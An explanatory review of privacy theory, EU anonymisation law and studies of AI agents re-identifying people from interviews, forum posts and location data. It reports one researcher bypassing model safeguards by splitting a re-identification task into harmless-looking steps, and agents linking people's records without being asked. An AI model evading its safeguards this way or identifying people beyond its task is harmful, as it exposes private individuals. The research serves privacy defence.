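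In 2022, Brown and colleagues could assume that software would miss what a question about custody implies, but current models understand it easily. A company can therefore find and remove far more of Alice's secret than it could then, while an attacker can infer far more from whatever the company missed. Better models don't solve the other problem, that the messages may not show who was supposed to know the secret. Even a human reader can't tell from Bob's text to Charlie whether Alice had asked Bob to keep quiet.

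### One framework for every prompt

People now type their secrets directly into chatbots. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that protect a prompt before it reaches a model run by another company, and argues that no single framework can protect prompts well for every use.

They began with 228 papers cited in four surveys and kept the 31 that dealt with prompts. More than three-quarters of these proposed a method for all uses of language models, and more than half did not discuss the method's limitations. All eleven publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use. Nearly half of the tools ran a model locally, and the others removed sensitive words or used secure hardware. None used differential privacy, although it is prominent in the research.

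Ganesh and colleagues want a framework to offer five things: protection guarantees, good answers, efficiency, adaptability to different subjects, and ease of use. They think better engineering won't remove two conflicts among these goals. The first is between guarantees and good answers. Differential privacy for prompts usually works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, and two prompts with similar numbers may differ in meaning. Hiding every relevant difference in meaning takes so much noise that the answers get worse. A system with a weaker guarantee might replace the name of a medicine with that of a similar one, and anyone who saw the altered prompt could still guess the illness. The second conflict is between adaptability and ease of use, because a tool that suits every situation needs users who can explain what each situation requires.

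This criticism also applies to existing attempts to build contextual integrity into software. Ganesh and colleagues find that many of them reduce the theory to a fixed list of forbidden items, taken from a law, a survey or the developers' judgement, and delete whatever matches.

The review supports the claim that researchers have neglected context more strongly than the claim that a general framework is impossible. Its eleven tools came from a GitHub list and web searches, which may have missed products sold directly to hospitals or banks, and the two conflicts are plausible but not proven. The conflict over ease of use looks like the weaker of the two, since a capable model on the user's device could work out the situation without asking. Ganesh and colleagues barely address this possibility and refer readers to other work on whether software can learn context. They are more convincing when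 they recommend separate services for separate purposes, such as ChatGPT Health, which can apply safeguards suited to medical data.

### The reply from differential privacy

Defenders of differential privacy can accept most of this, because the definition was never meant to set norms. Patients, lawyers and ethics boards must decide whether the hospitals should sell statistics to a life insurer, and Bob is responsible if he tells Charlie about the divorce. If the definition had to settle such questions, no one could prove that an algorithm satisfied it.

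They can also point out, as Benthall and Cummings concede, that contextual integrity has no techniques of its own for preventing violations. Patient 6's doctor follows the norms of medicine by keeping quiet, but those norms don't limit what the bus company can learn from published data. A small ε still limits how much her record reveals, even if the company ignores every norm.

Both replies are correct, but a narrower version of the criticism still holds. A data holder who has met the bound may have more to do to protect people's privacy. In a table of diagnoses where each row holds one patient's secret, the bound covers most of what a patient would worry about. With messages, it may cover only a small part of what people would worry about, and reporting ε without explaining this gives them too much confidence.

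### Facts that nobody sent

Agents also pose a problem for contextual integrity. Suppose the bus company asks an agent why patient 6 keeps swapping her early shifts. The agent finds her local forum question about parking near a hearing and balance clinic, a photograph of her wearing a medical wristband, and a cousin's post wishing her luck with some tests. It reports that she probably has a balance disorder.

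In this template, the employer is the recipient, and there is a subject and a type of information. There is no sender, because nobody told the company anything about a balance disorder, and no transmission principle, because nobody agreed to terms for sharing that information. Each of the three posts had a sender and reached roughly the audience its author intended.

Nissenbaum described this problem in 2019, before language models could make such inferences. The article compares inference to a food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" facts from "lower-order" ones. The best-known case is the retailer Target, which worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects companies' usual argument that holding purchase records legitimately lets them use whatever they can derive from those records. If the norms let a company learn a medical fact only from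 the patient, inferring it is still a breach. An inference must therefore be evaluated separately from the data behind it.

So we can still use the theory to condemn the bus company, but it gives less guidance on what anyone should have done beforehand. Nissenbaum suggests that society may need to restrict the ingredients too, as US officials proposed for large purchases of ammonium nitrate. That works for bombs because making them takes large amounts of a few known ingredients. But an agent could have reached the same conclusion about patient 6 from different posts, and restricting everything that might contribute would mean restricting ordinary conversation.

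Nissenbaum is also increasingly convinced that the template needs another parameter, for how information is used. A rule could then forbid employers from using public posts to infer an employee's health, regardless of who wrote the posts or on what terms. This seems the most promising way to make the template handle inference by agents, but someone has to notice when a company breaks the rule. A doctor's letter to the company leaves a trace, while an inference made on the company's own computer may leave none that patient 6 could find.

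The 2019 article identifies a deeper gap concerning what it calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and raw location coordinates. Norms apply to information that people understand, and a list of coordinates means nothing to most people until someone infers from it a weekly visit to a clinic. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a symposium on contextual integrity where speakers described a similar problem with groups that exist only because an analysis has put people into them, and so have no norms of their own. The report also calls for extending the theory to language models.

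Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, propose a new term, "semantic privacy", for the protection of sensitive facts that the data does not state but that someone could infer from it. They say that standard differential privacy can't capture such facts because it assumes independent records. That is not quite right, since the guarantee holds however the records are related. Related records do affect how well the guarantee protects a particular person, as Alice's case showed.

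### Tests of whether models respect norms

If a model could judge norms reliably, it could filter a user's prompts or decline to pass on a secret. Researchers have been testing this since ConfAIde (Mireshghallah et al., 2024), which gave models increasingly complex tasks, from rating how sensitive a type of information is to writing up a meeting at which somebody had shared a secret. In situations where people would have kept information private, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes the finding as a gap between models' judgements and people's norms that grows as the situations become richer.

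PrivacyLens, by Shao and colleagues, also from 2024, compared models' answers about privacy with their actions. It expanded each privacy norm into a short story and then into a record of an agent at work, up to the point where the agent had to act, for instance by sending an email. The researchers asked the model whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and also had it take the final step. Models that answered correctly often leaked the information anyway. GPT-4 leaked information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

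Both sets of figures come from models that are several generations old, so the scores are more dated than the test designs. Later tests cover a broader and more realistic range of situations.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| CI-Bench (2024) | Judge flows of information in 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails from eight domains |
| PrivaCI-Bench (2025) | Decide whether flows comply with the law, using regulations and real court cases |
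| AgentDAM (2025) | Complete tasks on websites without using or disclosing private details unnecessarily |
| CI-Work (2026) | Do office work with retrieved documents that mix essential and sensitive information |
| AgentCIScope (2026) | Carry out tasks that take many steps across several applications |

*IDP-Bench* (2026) covers information that concerns several people at once, which is the difficulty with Alice's divorce.

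Results are mixed on whether larger models do better. *CI-Work* (2026) found that the leading models it tested were fragile in office tasks, and that neither larger models nor longer reasoning solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that larger models generally did better on contextual integrity tasks. These findings could both hold if size helps a model understand a norm more than it helps the model apply that norm while working on something else with dozens of documents. Other agents' behavior also had an effect in *Got a Secret?* (2026), where agents became more likely to share sensitive details after others around them had done so.

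Training helps somewhat. One method, CI-RL, uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for good outputs, checking each one for a prepared list of forbidden strings or attributes. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises this reward as too narrow. A model that avoids "dizzy spells" but writes that a driver "has been a little unsteady lately" might pass. CI-RL also doesn't cover agents that use tools or remember earlier conversations, whereas PrivacyAlign's annotated data does.

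Other developers prefer not to rely on the model's judgement. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for systems that search a company's documents, applies explicit rules about roles and transmission principles without using a language model to decide. This makes its decisions predictable, but someone still has to write a rule for every situation that matters.

Almost all of these tests measure how well a model keeps secrets as an assistant. The model already has access to the secret, a user makes a legitimate request for help, and the score depends on whether the secret ends up somewhere it shouldn't. The results are useful to anyone who gives an agent access to their email, but *PrivacyFlow* notes that existing privacy tests cover one task at a time, while a real assistant carries what it learns into later work.

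An attacker's agent, by contrast, starts without the secret and works for the person who wants it. The attacker chooses the model and the instructions, and can train a model with public weights not to refuse and run it on private hardware. Well-behaved commercial models may still deter casual snoopers, but even a careful model would struggle to recognise the bus company's enquiry as snooping, since reading a forum post about parking breaks no norm. A model that is good at spotting sensitive details is also good at collecting them for someone else. A hospital that wants to publish patient interviews can therefore use these tests to choose its own assistant, but not to find out what its readers' agents will be able to work out.

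## The view that anonymity need only withstand a realistic attacker

A hospital that wants to publish patient interviews could ask who would try to identify the patients and what that would take. Data protection law applies much the same test, and so do statisticians who work on disclosure control, the practice of releasing official data without exposing the people in it. On this view, the hospital must make identification so unlikely that the remaining risk is negligible, but it doesn't have to defeat every conceivable attacker.

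### Why accept any risk

Noise makes data less useful. Suppose a cancer registry must answer a hundred questions about the same patients with a total privacy budget of ε = 1. If it splits the budget evenly, each answer gets ε = 0.01 and Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 141. The advanced composition bound, with δ′ = 10⁻⁶, reduces that to about 77. Either amount would hide a local cluster of 40 cases. Detecting such clusters is one purpose of a cancer registry, and the patients in them presumably want the cause found as well as their privacy protected.

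Access controls can keep data from many people who might abuse it. Statistics offices often let vetted researchers work on detailed records in a secure room or on a remote system, where staff check results before releasing them. Many offices plan this access with the Five Safes, a checklist from the UK's Office for National Statistics that covers the project, people, setting, data and outputs. Differential privacy takes no account of such precautions, so exact records fail its definition whether they are kept in a secure room or posted online.

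Supporters of differential privacy also fall back on realistic attackers when budgets are large, as they do for Urania at ε = 25.

### Recital 26 and the Court of Justice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person. Anonymous information falls outside it, so a company does not need a legal basis under the GDPR to keep anonymous interviews indefinitely, sell them or train a model on them.

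Under Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the regulation, a data holder deciding whether somebody is identifiable must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify that person, whether by the holder or by someone else. Under the wording reprinted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, the holder must weigh objective factors such as cost, time, the technology available now and how technology is developing.

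The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a data holder can disregard a means of identifying someone as unlikely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, because the law forbids the identification or because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. In *Breyer* (2016) the Court held that an IP address is personal data for a website operator that has a legal route to the internet provider's customer records.

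Its most important recent ruling is *EDPS v SRB*. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the case arose from the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors as part of deciding whether they deserved compensation. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and passed comments on to a consulting firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the people who commented about this transfer.

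The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in the consultants' hands. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) sets out the Court's three answers:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who lacks the key.
- The duty to tell people where their data will go applies when the holder collects it, so the consultants' position made no difference to what the SRB owed the commenters.

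The same file can therefore be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute that cannot identify anyone, the records may be anonymous for the institute, but the hospital must still treat its own copy as personal data.

### The motivated intruder

In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asks data holders to imagine a realistic attacker called a "motivated intruder", who starts with no special knowledge but wants to identify somebody in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent and can use the internet, libraries and public records. The intruder will also question people who might know more, or advertise for information, but does not have hacking skills or specialist equipment and does not resort to burglary.

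A data holder can try to re-identify people in a dataset before releasing it, as an attacker would. A staff member could search newspaper archives for the events in a transcript, or social media for its details, and see whether a name turns up. This produces evidence about the actual dataset, which ε doesn't provide.

The test already assumes a competent attacker, so agents don't require a new definition. But they let a competent person get much more done in an afternoon. An agent can search the archives, compare social media profiles and follow up every weak clue, and the person using it needs little skill or patience.

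### The European Data Protection Board's draft

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July 2026. The guidelines would replace an opinion from 2014. According to Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?*, the older opinion required data holders to eliminate all means of re-identification, even if that meant destroying the raw identifiers. The draft follows *EDPS v SRB* in treating anonymity as a separate question for each recipient, which brings it closer to the UK position. The consultation ran until 30 October, and the final wording may differ.

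The draft offers two ways to assess a dataset. In the contextual approach, the holder lists everyone who might receive the data and considers what each could do with it. This is the full legal test, but the holder may overlook a recipient's resources and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. In the simplified approach, the holder ignores the differences between recipients and asks whether anyone could identify a person by any available means. This approach is more likely to treat anonymous data as personal. A holder can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if the first reveals a possible attack.

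Both approaches use the same three criteria. A dataset passes No Record Isolation if no combination of values in it belongs to only one person. The hospital's 4-anonymous table fails because one patient has the only row with influenza and another has the only row with diabetes. The criterion includes the diagnosis as part of the record, whereas k-anonymity applies only to the quasi-identifiers. The four identical cancer rows pass, although those patients' neighbours can still learn the diagnosis. The separate No Inference criterion covers that risk.

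Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes No Linkage as the requirement that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. Sweeney's match between the hospital data and the voter list is the standard example of a violation. Answers to an opinion poll with no demographic questions would probably pass, since nobody has recorded the same answers anywhere else.

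Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the holder must investigate whether the failure lets someone identify a person. An interview transcript will almost always fail No Record Isolation, since no two people give the same interview. Whether a collection of transcripts counts as anonymous therefore depends on a contextual judgement about what recipients are likely to do.

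The EDPB gives different weight to the barriers that might hold a recipient back.

| Barrier | How far a data holder can rely on it |
|---|---|
| Recipients have no motive | Hardly at all, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident |
| A contract forbids re-identification | Only as a supplement to technical measures |
| The law forbids re-identification | Generally, unless there is evidence that people will break the law |
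| Only certain people have access | Yes, but the holder must still examine what those people, and anyone likely to get a leaked copy, could do |
| Identification takes too much time or money | Yes, if the effort is disproportionate |

Contracts may deserve more credit than this. A research institute that depends on hospital data has a strong reason to honour its agreements, because one breach could end its access everywhere. But this incentive works only if the hospital can detect a breach, and nobody can watch what a researcher types into an agent at home. The EDPB therefore seems right to require that contractual measures be verifiable and enforceable.

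Data can also count as personal for an organisation that can't itself identify the people in it. If the organisation is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who could identify them, the data counts as personal for both. It also counts as personal if the organisation could easily hire a specialist to identify them. A contractor that processes data on a hospital's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from the hospital's perspective, so a hospital can't make its records anonymous by outsourcing them.

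### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the recipient's perspective into the GDPR, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the addition to Article 4(1), which National Law Review reproduces, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

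The Commission's proposal therefore differs from the EDPB's draft in how it treats data that is transferred. Suppose a broker buys interview transcripts, cannot identify the speakers, and sells the transcripts to a company with a capable agent and a large customer database. The GDPR might apply only to the buyer under the Commission's wording, but it would also apply to the broker under the EDPB's reading.

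The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the revised definition of personal data in a joint opinion in February 2026. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their view that a definition should set out what personal data is "instead of what it is not". Member states also opposed the change, and a compromise text of 21 May dropped it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). A month later, the member states' Presidency circulated wording that matched the EDPB's position on transfers. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), making data available to someone who can identify the people in it may make the data personal for the sender too.

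On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on coded data and on when a person is identifiable. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, notes that talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament agrees its own position. Members of the Parliament had tabled more than a thousand amendments to the privacy rules by mid-October, according to *Ranking* (2026) by noyb, a campaign group that opposes the package. For now, the existing definition remains in force, and *EDPS v SRB* governs how to read it.

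### When attacks get cheaper

Suppose a human investigator needs a day, at a cost of £200, to try to identify the person in one interview. Attempting 1,000 interviews would cost £200,000, which a court could reasonably call disproportionate. If an agent can make each attempt for £2, the whole set costs £2,000, and someone curious about a single interview pays only £2. The interviews may then no longer count as legally anonymous, even though their content hasn't changed.

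The EDPB expects AI, and agentic AI in particular, to reduce the time and cost of re-identification, and says AI may speed up the collection of public information from scattered sources. Under paragraph 35 of the draft, once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, data that used to be anonymous becomes personal again, and its holder is accountable for processing it. A noisy count at ε = 0.1 does not need to be reassessed as re-identification gets easier.

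The draft is less demanding about who has to reassess their data. It describes periodic reassessment as good practice, and according to a footnote, holders who assessed a dataset under the 2014 opinion are not expected to do so again. The older opinion was strict, but those holders had no reason to consider AI agents, so their datasets may be the ones that most need reassessment.

Cheap attacks also weaken the other barriers. The EDPB allows a holder to consider what a re-identified record would be worth to an attacker, as far as that value offsets the effort. At £2 an attempt, curiosity can be enough of a motive. Legal prohibitions deter less when an inference may leave no trace, as with the bus company. A data holder may then find it harder to assume that people will obey the law, because the EDPB lists poor monitoring and enforcement among the evidence that can rebut that assumption.

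Differences in recipients' skill also matter less. In *OC v Commission* the Court judged a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because they were its intended readers and were better at research than the average person. Agents give average readers many of the same skills. For published data, this brings the contextual approach close to the simplified one, since anyone can obtain the text and use the same capable assistant. Recipients still differ in the private information they hold, which was decisive in *EDPS v SRB*. But a key is only one way to identify someone. If a shareholder's comment mentioned a village, a former job and the year of an inheritance, an agent could search for the author without the key.

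One of the EDPB's own examples has a similar weakness. A research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. It reasons that if the table leaked, whoever got hold of it would not know which people were in it, and so could not confidently link a row to a person. That is sensible if only relatives and friends know who took part in the study, but less so if some patients have posted about it, because an agent could find those posts.

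An attack that rarely succeeds can still affect whether a dataset counts as anonymous. If an agent identifies the speakers in 1% of 1,000 interviews, the EDPB would treat the whole collection as containing personal data unless the holder separates those ten interviews from the rest. But the attacker needs some way to tell which guesses are right. In another of the EDPB's examples, a technique that infers one employee's salary correctly doesn't count, because nobody using it could know which employee that was. An agent's ability to judge its own confidence is therefore legally important, as well as its overall accuracy.

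Supporters of the risk-based view can answer that Recital 26 already requires holders to consider how technology is developing, and that the EDPB recommends safety margins for this reason. They can also update the motivated intruder test by giving the transcripts to a current agent before release and counting the names it finds. Li's attack on the Anthropic interviews was in effect this test, run after publication. If the agent names people correctly, the hospital knows not to publish. If it names nobody, the result covers only the current agent, and the hospital has to guess how large a safety margin to leave for later agents.

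That guess matters less if the hospital keeps the interviews on its own system, because it can repeat the test every few months and withdraw access when an agent succeeds. If the interviews were available for public download, paragraph 35 would give the hospital new legal duties over its own copy, but the hospital could not retrieve the copies other people had downloaded.

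## How cheaply agents now re-identify people

An agent can now try to put a name to an interview, an online account or a phone's location history for four dollars or less. In 2008 this kind of work took two computer scientists and an algorithm they had designed for it. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) attacked about 100 million dated film ratings from 480,189 subscribers, which Netflix had published for its recommendation contest. Netflix had assured customers that they probably couldn't reliably identify their own records, even if they knew all their own ratings.

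The attacker starts with a few films the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates. The algorithm scores every record by how well it fits these clues, giving more weight to films that few people rated. It names a record only if the best score beats the second best by more than one and a half standard deviations. Eight films were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two films with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%. Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target might not be in the data. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, the algorithm usually reported no match.

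A few facts can be enough to identify someone because each one rules out most of the remaining records. Suppose a wrong record has a one-in-ten chance of fitting each fact the attacker knows. Among N records, the expected number that fit all m facts by accident is then at most N × (1/10)^m. For the Netflix data, that is about 4,800 records after two facts, 48 after four and 0.005 after eight. Ratings of obscure films rule out records faster, which is how two ratings could identify most subscribers. The number of facts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, so finding one person among sixty million takes about two more facts than finding one among Netflix's subscribers.

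### The same attack without the algorithm

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents and instructions in plain English. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random, gave the agent a few of one person's ratings and asked which record was that person's. To make the clues unreliable, they shifted about half the ratings by a star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agents could run code but not search the web. Given only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the 2008 method.

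The real gap is probably smaller. The 56.0% comes from a version of the old method that tolerated date errors of up to two weeks, but the test included errors of three weeks. With a three-week tolerance, the old method scored 60.2%. Claude 4.5 scored only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method scored at least 97%. The pool was also much smaller than the original, and it always contained the right record. The experiment is better evidence that the attack has become easy than that it has become much stronger.

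Ko and colleagues then gave an agent with web access some of the search histories that AOL, an internet provider, released in 2006. They picked forty histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. The agent made ten identifications that the researchers could corroborate with public evidence. Each one linked a name to every query in that person's history, including any about illness, debt or a lawsuit. Because the researchers chose the forty histories for their detail, the 25% success rate is not an estimate for search histories in general.

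Agents also linked records without being asked. The researchers built pairs of small tables with exactly one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When asked to find someone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 did so in 92% of cases and GPT-5 in 85%. The EDPB already warns about accidental identification, and agents that do more than they were asked make it more likely.

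### Five counts of the same interviews

Five research teams have attacked Anthropic's published interviews, and their counts of re-identifications range from 6 to 53. Li attacked them first, followed by Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Ko and colleagues, and Wen and Li, also attacked them. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) attacked the whole collection to find vulnerable interviews on which to test defences.

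| Study | Interviews attacked | Identified | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | A matching publication, sometimes with several authors |
| Ko and colleagues | The scientists' interviews | 6 | A named person, supported by several clues |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | A named person whom a human reader judged correct |
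| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | The same person in at least three of four runs |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | A person or a small group, such as a paper's authors |

The counts differ mainly because the teams started from different groups and accepted different evidence. Six out of 24 is 25%, but it is only 5% of the 125 scientists in the collection, and 43 is 3.4% of everyone interviewed. Scientists are unusually easy to re-identify because the interviewer asked them to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, which is often a paper that anyone can look up.

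Li used one model to find interviews that mentioned publications and an agent to search for matching papers. The agent rated seven matches "very high", and Li rejected one after reading the sources because the project seemed unpublished. Each attempt cost less than fifty cents and took about four minutes. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the task into harmless-looking steps. Lermen and colleagues didn't do this, and 22 of their 33 attempts ended in a refusal or no answer. They named eleven scientists and judged two of those names wrong.

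A single confident answer proved unreliable. In the first pass by Wen and Li, the agent gave a high-confidence answer for 124 interviews, but in 60 of them it had only recognised the published dataset. After a second look at those 60, 72 interviews had a named person attached. Only 42 of those names stayed the same across repeated runs, and a different form of the attack added one more. Repeated runs filter out lucky guesses, but not mistakes the agent makes every time. None of the five teams confirmed a match with the person concerned, so the true precision is unknown.

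### Accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the correct identities were known. A language model removed names, handles and web links from a summary of each person's posts, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the author. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each profile cost one to four dollars. On two small Reddit samples, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics with 72% precision and 9 of 36 people seeking career advice with 90% precision.

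If someone ran the same attack on 10,000 accounts like the ones from Hacker News, a recall of 67% would mean 6,700 correct names. If 90% of the names the agent gives are right, it would give about 7,440 in total, so about 740 accounts would get the wrong name and about 2,560 would get none. The attack would cost between $10,000 and $40,000.

The agent gives more wrong names if many accounts belong to people who can't be found. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts have an owner who can be found, and the agent wrongly names somebody for 5% of the other 9,000, the attacker gets 670 right names and about 520 wrong ones, so precision falls to 56%. The Hacker News test can't show whether 5% is realistic, because everyone in it had a public profile to find.

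In a larger experiment on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find 9% of the identifiable users, at 90% precision, if only one account in 10,000 had a match. A million accounts would then include 100 identifiable people, and the method would give nine right names and one wrong one. But they measured false alarms on only 5,000 accounts without a match. A single false alarm there would imply 200 per million, so the estimate must rest on a setting that produced none. Zero false alarms in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true rate of 0.06%, at which the method would give about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

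Their evidence on large crowds is stronger. In another test, they searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Models summarised each account, a similarity search produced a shortlist, and a stronger model compared the shortlisted accounts and rated its confidence. This found about 55% of the people at 90% precision. At 99% precision, the paper gives two figures for the same pool, 45.1% and 33.0%, while an adapted version of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%. Expanding the pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 reduced recall at 90% precision only from 68% to 55%, roughly as expected if each extra clue cuts the number of candidates by a constant factor.

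People who write more are easier to re-identify. Lermen and colleagues split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves and tried to match each user's halves using film opinions alone. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The Hacker News users were easy to re-identify. They had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they had little reason to hide where they worked, and the model that cleaned their profiles left in employers, universities, home cities and colleagues' names. A whistleblower would probably have avoided mentioning most of these. Lermen and colleagues concede that recall may be lower for ordinary accounts, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar. Wen and Li's results are evidence against this. Pooled across their agents, 90% of the high-confidence names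 were right when the speaker was a professor and 48% when the speaker was an actor, so precision measured on one group may not hold for another.

### Location histories

The best-designed test so far used location data. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland who agreed to let an agent try to identify them. They didn't screen anyone for online visibility. They simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, with errors and gaps like those in data that brokers sell. The agent worked out the likely addresses, searched public sources for people connected to those addresses, and stopped if the evidence was weak.

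The agent correctly named 18 of the 43 volunteers, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. It gave 19 names, one of them wrong. The researchers had judged from their own web searches that 25 of the volunteers were identifiable, which gives a success rate of 72% among that group. That rate depends on how hard the researchers looked, so 18 of 43 is the safer figure to quote. The agent found people more easily if they were listed in a public residential register, and it often failed when they lived in large apartment blocks.

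Thees and colleagues compare this with a 2007 study by Krumm, who named about 5% of 172 drivers from their GPS records using a free telephone directory. Thees and colleagues ran each case only once, on a convenience sample of volunteers who all lived in a country with good public registers. Still, it would be hard to convince a regulator that identifying these people takes disproportionate time and money when it costs about two dollars a person.

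### What web search adds

Agents can identify people from what a model learned in training as well as from what they look up. To separate the two, Wen and Li ran several models with and without search on their 822 artificial interviews, whose real-life subjects had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified 15–28% of the speakers. With search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash identified 47–48%. All three models have public weights, so an attacker can run them without a provider watching for misuse.

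Search mainly increased the number of people an attacker could identify with confidence. Kimi K3 offered a high-confidence name in 39% of interviews with search and 12% without it, and more than 93% of those names were correct in both cases. Confidence ratings are less reliable for some models. Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and the precision of its "very high" ratings fell from 99% to 55%.

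When a page naming the speaker turned up in the search results, the agents gave the right answer 91% of the time. But even the best agent found such a page for only 53% of interviews. Better search tools could therefore raise the success rate considerably, even if the models stopped improving. Speed is not an obstacle, since the five most accurate configurations took between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview.

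The correct identities are known for these interviews, unlike those in the Anthropic collection, but the interviews are synthetic, which may help the attacker. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote them with instructions to include as many of each person's attributes as it naturally could. Everyone in the set also has a public web page, and someone with no online presence would be much harder to find.

### Why k-anonymity fails on text

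k-anonymity needs a list of quasi-identifiers, and the hospital's table had only three. In an interview, any detail could be one. One scientist in the Anthropic collection described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a public scholar profile, and the agent that Ko and colleagues used matched the two. Nobody would have thought to put a turn of phrase on the list.

Narayanan and Shmatikov made this argument about film ratings in 2008. What an attacker knows varies by target, so a film that identifies one subscriber may not help identify another, and no list of identifying details drawn up in advance works for everyone. They also found that the vast majority of subscribers had no similar record in the data. Putting these subscribers into groups of k would mean blurring their records until little of value remained.

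The arithmetic is just as discouraging for text. If each detail fits one person in ten, seven details will fit about six people in a country of sixty million, and eight or nine will probably fit only the speaker. To keep four plausible candidates, the hospital could leave only about seven such details in an entire interview. A patient describing a job, a family and an illness reveals more than that in a few minutes.

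Li and colleagues had a model rewrite the 53 vulnerable interviews to hide a fixed list of eight standard attributes, including age, occupation, location and education, and then attacked the results with three agents. Between 3 and 14 speakers remained identifiable, depending on the models used. When a model with web search first listed what to hide in each interview, the number fell to between 0 and 7. Tailoring the list helps, but each list reflects what one model noticed at one time, and nobody can count how many people in the world fit the remaining text.

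k-anonymity is therefore no protection for free text against an agent with web search, and choosing a larger k does not help. Location histories have the same problem. Thees and colleagues cite research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. The method still has some use for narrow tables, where the holder can list every column that an outsider might know and the diagnoses within each group vary.

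### Defences that rewrite the text

People usually clean transcripts with software that masks names, places and dates. Wen and Li compared this with stronger measures on 143 of their artificial interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of twelve attacking configurations had already solved, which is why the rates without any defence are so high. A cautious publisher should look at the last column, which gives the result for whichever attacker did best against each defence.

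| Defence | Characters changed | Average success | Best attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marked as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instructing the agent to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% | 58.0% |

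Masking does little because phrases such as "I ran the clinic for six years before moving into research" contain no names to mask. Adding false details works better, but some agents noticed the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right name. False details also damage the data, and an attacker misled by them may blame a stranger.

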